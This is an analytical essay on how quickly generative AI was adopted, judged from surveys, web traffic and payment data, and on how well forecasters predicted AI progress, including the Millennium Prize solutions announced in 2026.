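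*OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that OpenAI had aimed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, so it was about eight months late. The company had earlier underestimated the number of users in the first week by a factor of ten.

ChatGPT still took only about 44 months to reach a billion users, compared with 49 for TikTok, 92 for Instagram and 103 for Facebook. Meta AI took 20 months and Google's Gemini about 41, according to their owners, but the companies were counting monthly users, and both products come inside apps and phones that billions of people already had. Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, estimated in May 2026 that Gemini had 662 million monthly users, when Google was claiming 900 million.

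### What the surveys ask

Researchers have to survey people to find out what share of a population has adopted generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, because user counts don't show this. The results depend heavily on the questions they ask.

In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 American adults about chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, reports that 49 percent had ever used one and 24 percent used one daily. In November, Telecompaper's *GenAI now used by 75 percent of US adults* reported a survey by the CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google and Amazon. In that survey, 75 percent had used generative AI and 30 percent used it daily.

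The two surveys differ by 26 points on the share of people who have ever used the technology, but by only 6 on the share who use it daily. They were nine months apart, which probably accounts for some of the gap. "Generative AI" is also a broader category than "chatbot", so someone who once made a funny picture on a phone may count it in one survey and not in the other. Daily users are less likely to be unsure whether their use counts, so the daily figures are better evidence of adoption.

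Pew's survey also suggests a limit on how many adults will have used a chatbot by early 2027. Of those who had never used one, 67 percent said they were not too likely or not at all likely to start within a year. This group makes up about a third of all adults, which would put the limit at roughly two thirds. People predict their own purchases badly, as the Picturephone survey showed, but the most common reason non-users gave was lack of interest, and a better model may not change that.

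Survey results for workers are steadier. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) is a quarterly series based on one question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share of workers aged 18 to 64 who said yes rose from 33.3 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The CCIA's figure for November was 47 percent. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that a smaller share of workers, 39.2 percent, had used it for work in the previous week, up from 28.2 percent in 2024.

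### Firms, web traffic and payments

Surveys of firms produce much lower numbers. The US Census Bureau polls a large sample of businesses every two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks. Under 4 percent said yes in autumn 2023, and about 10 percent two years later. The bureau then reworded the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the share jumped to about 17 percent. Nearly all of the added firms had already been using AI for work that the old question left out.

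*AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 20 percent of firms with at least ten employees in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used some kind of AI in 2025. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 52 percent did. Most firms are small, so the share of firms that use AI doesn't show how many people work at them. If a town had 95 firms of 20 people and five firms of 1,000, and only the five large firms used AI, 5 percent of firms would be users, but they would employ 72 percent of the workers. A firm can also report that it doesn't use AI while its employees use ChatGPT at work, since many of them started without asking anyone.

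Website traffic data don't depend on what people remember or admit. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* counted visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites, removed duplicates and divided by population. The average share across the countries covered rose from about 18 percent in January 2025 to 28 percent a year later, and Singapore's rose from 36 to 63 percent. The data leave out AI built into other software, which is how companies increasingly use it.

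Microsoft estimates AI use from its own products, then adjusts for people who use other companies' devices. It put the American share at about 28 percent of working-age people in the second half of 2025, 24th in the world. Use varies widely within the country. *Is AI the most rapidly adopted technology ever?* (Thomas, 2026) reports Microsoft's figure of 57.2 percent for Douglas County, Kansas, home of the state's largest university, while most counties in Kansas had less than half that. Microsoft's September report covered 147 economies, and MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) gives its main American finding as a stall in adoption. Yet the share of American workers who used generative AI for their jobs rose by almost two points between the first and second quarters of 2026. Both results could be right if people who already used AI at home began to use it at work.

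Very few households pay for generative AI. PNC, an American bank, found in its card data that about 2 percent of households had a subscription, and Bank of America found about 3 percent among its own customers in March 2026. About 25 percent paid for streaming. The typical AI subscriber in PNC's data paid $20 a month and stayed for seven months. But the number of paying households had grown quickly, by about 155 percent in a year.

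Two percent of American households is under three million, which looks low beside the more than 50 million subscribers worldwide that OpenAI reported early in 2026. Bank data may miss some subscribers, since a subscription bought through Apple's app store can appear on a statement as a payment to Apple. It also omits licences that employers pay for. In December, OpenAI announced more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). This count included business plans and the earlier one didn't, so the doubling is partly due to the change in definition. The new total is about 8 percent of weekly users. The share was roughly 5 percent in July 2025, counting only individual plans, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025).

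Revenue can be used to check these claims. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), put the company's annualised revenue at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Fifty million subscribers at $20 a month would bring in $12 billion a year. Business customers supplied a little over 40 percent of revenue, leaving just under $12 billion of a $20 billion total, so the subscriber count is consistent with the revenue. Most users spend little. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was earning about $25 a year per weekly user.

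| What is counted | Reported by | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who have ever used a chatbot | Pew, in Illingworth | February 2026 | 49% |
| US adults who use a chatbot daily | Pew, in Illingworth | February 2026 | 24% |
| US adults who have ever used generative AI | CCIA, in Telecompaper | November 2026 | 75% |
| US adults who use generative AI daily | CCIA, in Telecompaper | November 2026 | 30% |
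| US workers who use it for their job | Bick and colleagues | April–June 2026 | 45% |
| US work hours in which workers use it | FRED Blog | April–June 2026 | 6.3% |
| Firms with ten or more staff that use any AI, OECD countries | Gibson | 2025 | 20% |
| Visitors to three chatbot sites as a share of population | OECD | January 2026 | 28% |
| US households that pay for it | PNC, in Illingworth | 2026 | about 2% |

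The 75 percent and 2 percent figures in this table describe the same country in the same year, so a promoter and a skeptic can each cite a true number.

### "The fastest-adopted technology ever"

Supporters of this claim compare technologies by the number of years since launch. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), which reports the first nationally representative American surveys on the subject, dates each technology's launch from its first mass-market product. It uses ChatGPT for generative AI, the IBM PC of 1981 for the personal computer, and the opening to commercial traffic in 1995 for the internet. An update, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), puts adoption of generative AI at about 55 percent of working-age Americans almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. The PC had reached about 20 percent after three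 years and the internet about 30 percent. Generative AI's lead over the PC was much smaller at work.

The research group Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in *After the ChatGPT Moment*. Thomas, who teaches media history at the University of Kansas, is convinced that nothing has ever grown faster than generative AI. He points out that America Online went public in 1992 but that it took until 2001 for just over half of American households to have the internet. The historian Sean Seyer agreed about the speed but said that AI was "piggybacking" on electricity and broadband networks, much as the early internet did on telephone lines.

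Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the comparison. The first version of the survey, published in 2024, reported that about 40 percent of adults had used generative AI, and Narayanan called it a "hype case study". He pointed out that someone who had asked ChatGPT for one limerick in the past month would count as an adopter (Fortune, 2024). The survey paper also reported that workers used AI in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that a fair comparison has to account for hours of use and for price, because a PC in the early 1980s cost well over a thousand dollars and a chatbot cost nothing.

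The objection about price is correct, but it only explains why generative AI spread so fast. The objection about hours is harder to settle, because the PC figures are shares of workers, not of work hours. About a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984. If they spent a quarter of their working time on it, computers were in use for about 6 percent of all work hours, almost exactly the share for generative AI in mid-2026. The PC share would be much higher if most of these workers were clerks who sat at a terminal all day, and much lower if they only printed a weekly report.

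Growth since 2024 gives the skeptics some further support. Work use rose from 33.3 to 45.2 percent in seven quarters. Fitting Griliches's S-curve to that rise, with a ceiling of 100 percent, gives a growth rate b of about 0.29 a year. At that rate, the climb from 10 to 90 percent takes about 15 years. If the fit starts from the next survey, when the share dipped to 31.0 percent, b rises to about 0.4 and the climb takes 11 years, about the same as for smartphones. A lower ceiling would also shorten the climb somewhat.

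Generative AI spread unusually fast only at the start. At a b of 0.29, going from 1 percent of workers to a third would have taken more than 13 years, but it took less than two. So its adoption doesn't follow a single S-curve. Many people who already had everything they needed tried it at once, and the rest are joining at an ordinary pace.

### From adults to hours

The gap between the share of people who use generative AI and the share of work it touches opens in several steps. In late 2024, 45 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it for any purpose. Among those with jobs, 27 percent had used it for work in the previous week and 10 percent had used it every workday. The survey put the share of all work hours in which people used it somewhere between 1 and 7 percent, and the best estimate from about that time was 4.1 percent. Dividing 4.1 by 27 shows that weekly users had AI's help in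 about 15 percent of their hours:

0.27 × 0.15 ≈ 0.04

By the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of workers were weekly users and the share of hours was 6.3 percent:

0.392 × 0.16 ≈ 0.063

If users work about as many hours as other people, the average weekly user had AI's help for about six hours of a 40-hour week in 2024 and a little more than six in 2026. Most of the growth in hours therefore came from new users.

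The time that workers think they save has followed the same path. Bick, Blandin and Deming ask people who used generative AI at work in the previous week how many extra hours the same work would have taken without it (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, 2026). Across all workers, including those who save nothing, the reported savings equal 2.2 percent of work hours, up from 1.6 percent when the series began. Weekly users report saving a little over two hours a week, about the same as at the start, even though the models improved enormously in between. The wording of the survey may partly explain why this figure has barely changed. The top answer is "more than 4 additional hours", so a programmer whose savings rose from five hours to twenty would give the same answer both times.

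In slides on how slowly people adapt, Narayanan converted the early figure for AI-assisted hours into a productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, in effect assuming that AI makes an assisted hour 25 percent more productive. Applying the same assumption to 6.3 percent of hours gives about 1.6 points, somewhat below the workers' own estimate.

Heavy use is also concentrated in a few kinds of work. The St. Louis Fed's 2026 summary of *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), published under the same title, reports that in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. At least half of workers use it in only 40 percent of occupations, and for less than 3 percent of job tasks. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by economists from OpenAI and several universities, found that more than 70 percent of messages sent by individual users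 in the summer of 2025 were unrelated to work.

### Effects on productivity and jobs

Controlled studies show that AI can make a large difference to a particular job. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that when a software company gave an AI assistant to more than 5,000 customer-service agents, they resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and the newest agents gained most. The effect on the whole economy could still be small, because most jobs contain less work that AI can speed up.

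Self-reported savings are weaker evidence. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers worked on their own projects with and without AI tools. They believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but measured times showed they were 19 percent slower. Today's tools are far more capable, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is still a reason to doubt surveys. The CCIA's respondents reported saving around six hours a week. With 47 percent of workers using AI, that would come to about 7 percent of all hours, three times the figure from Bick and colleagues.

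Even the lower figure may overstate the effect on output, since a worker who finishes early may not start something else. If firms had used every saved hour to produce more, a 2.2 percent saving spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's launch would have added about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In their 2025 update, Bick and colleagues found faster growth, relative to the pre-pandemic trend, in industries whose workers reported larger savings. They presented this as a correlation, which could have arisen because industries that were already doing well took up AI sooner.

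An early study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to government records of their hours and earnings. It covered 11 occupations that chatbots seemed most likely to change, including accounting, journalism and software development. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but their pay and hours had changed no differently from those of other workers. The estimates ruled out an average effect larger than 1 percent. But the records ended in 2024, when chatbots could answer questions but seldom carry out a whole task.

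Since then the argument has moved to young workers. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford used payroll data and reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), from Brynjolfsson's Stanford Digital Economy Lab, follows the later research. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) found that junior employment also fell at firms that had adopted AI relative to firms that hadn't, while senior employment stayed roughly level. Employers were also removing from their junior job ads the tasks that AI can do.

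Other results make it harder to blame AI. Humlum and Vestergaard returned to the Danish data in 2026 and found a similar age pattern, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were the cause, the firms that promoted it should have changed most. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that AI no longer explains the fall in the junior share of hiring once they account for which jobs people can do remotely. Yale's Budget Lab found little relationship between exposure to AI and changes in total employment.

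The Danish test could miss an effect of AI, because one firm can encourage chatbots without reorganising anything, while another quietly stops hiring trainees because it expects AI to do their work. The American comparison could overstate the effect, because firms that adopt AI early differ from the rest in many ways. The fall in junior hiring looks real, and AI probably explains part of it, but nobody has yet shown how much.

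Few skeptics in 2022 predicted how many people would use chatbots or by when. They mostly relied on how long earlier technologies had taken to spread, and individuals adopted generative AI much faster than that. A third of American workers were using it for their jobs within two years, and a billion people a week were using ChatGPT within four. The skeptics' forecast for the economy has held so far. Workers use AI in about one of every sixteen working hours, and its effect on national productivity and total employment is still too small to measure with confidence.

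The seven features that go with fast adoption may explain why. Scored the same way as the earlier cases, ChatGPT in 2022 gets about 6½ out of 7 for home use, losing half a point because its benefit was still uncertain. Rebuilding a company's customer service around the same model gets about 3½, the same as putting a motor on every factory machine in 1900, because several managers have to agree, the company must guard against costly mistakes, and jobs must be redesigned. As in the earlier cases, the low score is more informative, and it applies to the use that would raise productivity most.

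## Forecasts of AI progress that can now be scored

A forecast that AI will match people at nearly everything by 2035 can't be scored yet, but enough narrower predictions about AI have come due to show whether forecasters tended to expect progress too early or too late. The earliest large collection of these predictions dates from 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out.

### The 2022 tournament

That year the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and biological weapons. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had come due by 2025, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

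One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance, and the domain experts had given it 8.6 percent. Both groups also underestimated AI scores on three benchmarks, standard sets of test questions for comparing AI systems.

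| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

It's fairer to count the four questions as roughly one, because language models improved faster than people expected and that raised all four results. On average, the experts gave the actual outcomes a 25 percent chance and the superforecasters gave them 10 percent. If the questions were independent, multiplying down the columns would give the chance of all four happening, about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters.

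The same people expected too much of two climate technologies. Producers make green hydrogen by splitting water with renewable electricity. The superforecasters' median forecast for its cost in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured about 0.01 million, so the forecasts were about 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

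Applying the same discount for hype to every question would have improved the energy forecasts and made the AI forecasts worse. The AI questions were about capability milestones, which one laboratory could reach with one model. The amount of carbon captured depends on how many large plants companies finance and build, and few customers pay for carbon capture.

Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the individual forecasters didn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the recent trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned rare disasters that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still didn't beat the trend formula,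 much as in the back-tests of energy costs. A trend line would have been little help with the olympiad because there was no series of AI medals to extend.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found no link between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-run dangers, so the scores don't show whose long-run forecasts to trust. A more direct test comes in 2030, when the institute will check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

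### One year ahead

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. The 421 people who answered expected unusually fast progress. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Though many feared AI, they count as promoters here because they expected it to advance fast.

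Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
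| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two rows have a second starting figure because OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model, while the survey was open.

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two others, and too high on one, SWE-bench Verified. Some had argued that AI companies trained their models specifically to do well on that benchmark, and that scores usually rise quickly once they start to climb. Both arguments were reasonable, and Epoch AI's writer was puzzled that the scores hadn't come closer to 90 percent. On Cybench, some forecasters stressed how hard the tasks were without working out what the recent trend implied.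 Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because such scores might attract scrutiny.

The largest error was on revenue. The survey gave a starting point of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of about 3.4 times, which would have turned $6.4 billion into roughly $22 billion. The outdated figure explains about 40 percent of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing nearly fivefold in a year, which even these forecasters hadn't expected.

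Participants could also give a range that they were 80 percent sure would contain the answer. Across the seven questions in the table, about 77 percent of the ranges did, which is close to ideal. For revenue, only 58 percent did.

The survey also covered the risk levels OpenAI assigns to its own models. The forecasters rightly thought it more likely than not that the levels for hacking and for acting autonomously would rise from low to medium. They gave only a 30 percent chance that the level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, but it did. Many had correctly argued that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat, but OpenAI's definition of high also covered helping people with basic training to make a known one.

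People who expected human-level machines after 2030 made slightly more accurate forecasts than those who expected them by 2030, though the difference could easily be chance. Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think human-level machines are decades away, because they doubt that the tests measure what matters. The tasks in RE-Bench, for instance, are tidy and give quick feedback, while researchers at an AI company work with millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. A correct forecast of the score therefore doesn't establish how much of the researchers' work AI can do.

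### Promoters' dates that have passed

In a talk published in 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Even on a generous reading, this didn't happen until 1996, 28 years after their deadline, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s.

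More recent misses have been smaller. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In January 2026 he made a similar prediction for the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. That October, Google said AI generated nearly half of its new code. At about the same time, Amodei said his forecast had come true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, but he hadn't limited his original forecast to them.

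The most carefully stated promoter's forecast is probably *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. It predicted that AI agents would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the best actual score was about 75 percent. The group later graded its numerical predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, changes that the group expected to take two years would take about three. The slower-than-hype rule usually lacks an estimate of how much to discount a forecast. This result provides one, although the estimate comes from one group and one year.

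The Epoch AI writer who analysed the AI Digest survey also acknowledges that one of his own forecasts was too high. In May 2025 he expected the best FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50 percent by the end of the year, but it was 40.7 percent. He thinks he gave too much weight to o3, which had raised the score from 2 percent to about 24 percent soon after the benchmark came out. Many survey participants seem to have done the same. Their median forecast was well below the eventual result until o3 was announced, then rose to somewhat above it.

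Longer-range forecasts have swung in a similar way. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, moved his median date for AGI from 2028 to around 2030 during 2025, then moved his dates earlier again in 2026. Less bullish forecasters also raised their expectations. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a 2025 question about how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. Superforecasters' most common first choice rose from "technology of the decade", a level that includes credit cards, to "technology of the century", alongside electricity (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

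### A Millennium Prize Problem by 2027

That repeated question comes from a survey the institute began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from universities, industry and policy groups, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. The panel's clearest failure so far concerns mathematics.

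In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve another or substantially assist in solving it. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). If the probability rises evenly between 2030 and 2040, it passes 50 percent in 2038.

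The first two numbers are almost what a simple base rate gives. If people solve one problem every 25 years on average, the chance of at least one solution within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−t/25)

The roughly 2.3 years from September 2025 to the end of 2027 give 9 percent, and the 5.3 years to the end of 2030 give 19 percent. The experts may have reached their numbers differently, but up to 2030 they expected AI to contribute to solutions only about as often as mathematicians had produced them without it.

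OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents, working together for about 88 hours, found a flow that does this when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. One official version of the problem allows such a force. OpenAI's staff assigned versions of the problem to different groups of agents and passed useful ideas between them. Another model then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence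 in the result.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, with the company's model Claude and released 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof-checking programs. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

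Two solutions came within eleven weeks, from two companies, so the panel's miss is hard to put down to bad luck.

#### Did the promoter get it right?

At the beginning of 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half, or by around July 2026. A rival solved it two months after that date. The slower-than-hype rule held by the strict test, but a forecaster who had believed Hassabis would have been wrong by two months, while the panel's median was about twelve years too late.

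In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains how he weighed Hassabis's remark. He started with the age of the problems, which averaged about a century. The biggest influence on his forecast was his judgment of how seriously to take a chief executive's public statement. He forecast 40 percent by 2030, twice the median of the other superforecasters, whom he had expected to give the statement more weight.

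#### What the question required

Mayland gave only 2 percent for 2027, however, because of the question's wording. The question resolves as "Yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one with substantial help from AI. The institute awards a prize only when at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians have generally accepted the work. This took more than seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. Mayland concluded that a "Yes" by the end of 2027 was nearly impossible, whatever AI could do.

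He may turn out to be right about the formal result. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the problem "apparently" settled and said the institute was deliberately not rushing its evaluation. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, says the news of a formally verified Riemann proof has "enormous historic significance" but that human understanding of the proof still has a long way to go. The panel's organisers could count these statements as credible reports of a solution, since their question doesn't mention the prize, or they could wait for the formal process, which can't finish before late 2028.

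The decision on how to resolve the question will greatly affect the scores. A 10 percent forecast gets a very poor Brier score of 1.62 if the question resolves as "Yes" and a nearly perfect 0.02 if it resolves as "No". A "No" would show that some forecasters had read the rules carefully, but the forecast would still be wrong about what AI could do, which is what most readers of the report wanted to know.

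Other forecasts had similarly detailed conditions. In June 2026, the median date on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, based on only 17 forecasters. To count, the AI had to work independently and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. On the same site, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) had simpler wording and stood at 38 percent in November 2025, with 230 forecasters.

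### The skeptics' written reasons

The panel's organisers also asked people to explain their forecasts, so it's possible to see which of the skeptics' arguments failed.

Many forecasters who gave low probabilities relied on the base rate of one solution in 25 years. That rate reflected human mathematicians working at human speed, just as the four-year average for vaccines reflected development without emergency funding. Those who gave high probabilities mostly ignored the base rate or said that AI changed it.

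Other skeptics argued that contests are a poor guide to research. One mathematician wrote that olympiad problems need only known techniques and an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. The two kinds of problem do differ, but AI succeeded at the second little more than a year after the first. Skeptics also pointed to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where models were solving fewer than 10 percent of the problems in 2025. That was a fair description of the models of the time, but it was little help in predicting what the following year's models could do.

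Several skeptics thought that because the problems demanded new concepts, language models could not do this kind of mathematics at all and researchers would need an entirely new design. OpenAI has not published the design of the model it used, but it describes agents that read, exchanged messages and ran code, as the systems of 2025 already did. It attributes the result to a more capable model and a great many agents, and nothing in its account suggests an entirely new design.

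One skeptic doubted that training a model by rewarding correct answers could take it past human experts, since someone has to set problems whose answers can be checked. Some of the more optimistic forecasters had stressed that mathematics is unusually easy to verify. A computer can check a proof that no human has ever seen, so this obstacle was weaker in mathematics than it might be in medicine, for example.

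In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute was also skeptical, saying that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. In February 2026, the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that AI was "not so good at making a creative leap". As a forecast, her remark would have been wrong within seven months, but it doesn't count as a failed forecast because she was describing the models of the day and added that their abilities were improving all the time.

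The argument from the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules has held up. It concerns how slowly an institution accepts a result, which is usually what skeptics of technology get right.

### Harder benchmarks, longer tasks and hours of work

The panel's forecast for FrontierMath also looks too low. In mid-2025, when the best score was 19 percent, the median expert expected 75 percent by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50. Only 23 percent of the experts expected a score of 90 percent or more. These forecasts cover only the benchmark's first three tiers, not the much harder Tier 4. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of Tier 4, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A model that solves nearly all the hardest problems will almost certainly pass 75 percent on the easier ones, more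 than four years before the median expert expected.

AI Digest's readers had forecast the same benchmark a year ahead and were almost exactly right. The panel's experts were asked to forecast a period of more than five years and seem to have spread the remaining progress over all of it, though that progress took little more than one year.

The panel has also forecast METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks an AI can handle. METR defines a task's length as the time human experts take to do it, and a model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

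On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's forecast for the whole year and came within about 20 minutes of the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when a model would reach eight hours, roughly a full working day. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. METR estimated in 2025 that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, so at that pace a model would reach eight hours in early 2027. That date is rough, because a single model's result may lie above the trend, but the experts' 2030 date implies a sharp slowdown.

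The panel's adoption forecasts look much better. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American work hours by 2030. The share had reached 6.3 percent by the second quarter of 2026. At the end of 2030 it will be about 13 percent if it keeps gaining as many points each year as it has since late 2024, or about 23 percent if it keeps growing by the same percentage each year. The panel's forecast is midway between these two projections.

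The experts were too optimistic about driverless taxis, which they expected to provide 7.3 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2027. Waymo's half a million rides a week are about 0.5 percent of Murphy and colleagues' own estimate of total trips. Mayland forecast 2.2 percent because he thought companies would need a long time to expand from city to city and satisfy each regulator. Even reaching his figure would require the service to grow fourfold.

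The same panel's forecasts were far too slow on mathematics, roughly right so far on hours of work, and too fast on taxis. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models become more impressive as fast as the bulls predict but more useful only as fast as the bears predict. Most of the scored forecasts fit that view. The large exception is AI companies' revenue, a measure of usefulness, which grew faster than the bulls expected.

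### How the questions shaped the answers

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that expert surveys are prone to selection bias, anchoring and framing effects, and these exercises had all three. AI Digest recruited its forecasters mainly through social media and its own newsletter, and its outdated revenue figure probably anchored their forecasts. The panel's experts may also have anchored on a low estimate for working hours, because the organisers showed them an early figure of 2 percent, which researchers later revised to about 4.1 percent.

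The framing problem was more serious, and it affected one of the panel's most quoted results. The organisers described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people in most fields. In the "slow" scenario, it is a capable assistant that can handle about half of eight-hour freelance software jobs and can power a household robot that loads a dishwasher. Some critics thought this was far too much progress for a slow scenario, and there was no option for less. The organisers replied that people only had to choose the closest match, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

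The question was what share of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030. The original report presented the average answers as probabilities, with a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and a 28 percent chance of slow progress, but a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose one forecaster is certain that 30 percent of the panel will choose "slow", and another thinks there is a 30 percent chance that everyone will and a 70 percent chance that nobody will. Both would answer 30, but only the second thinks most of the panel might choose "slow".

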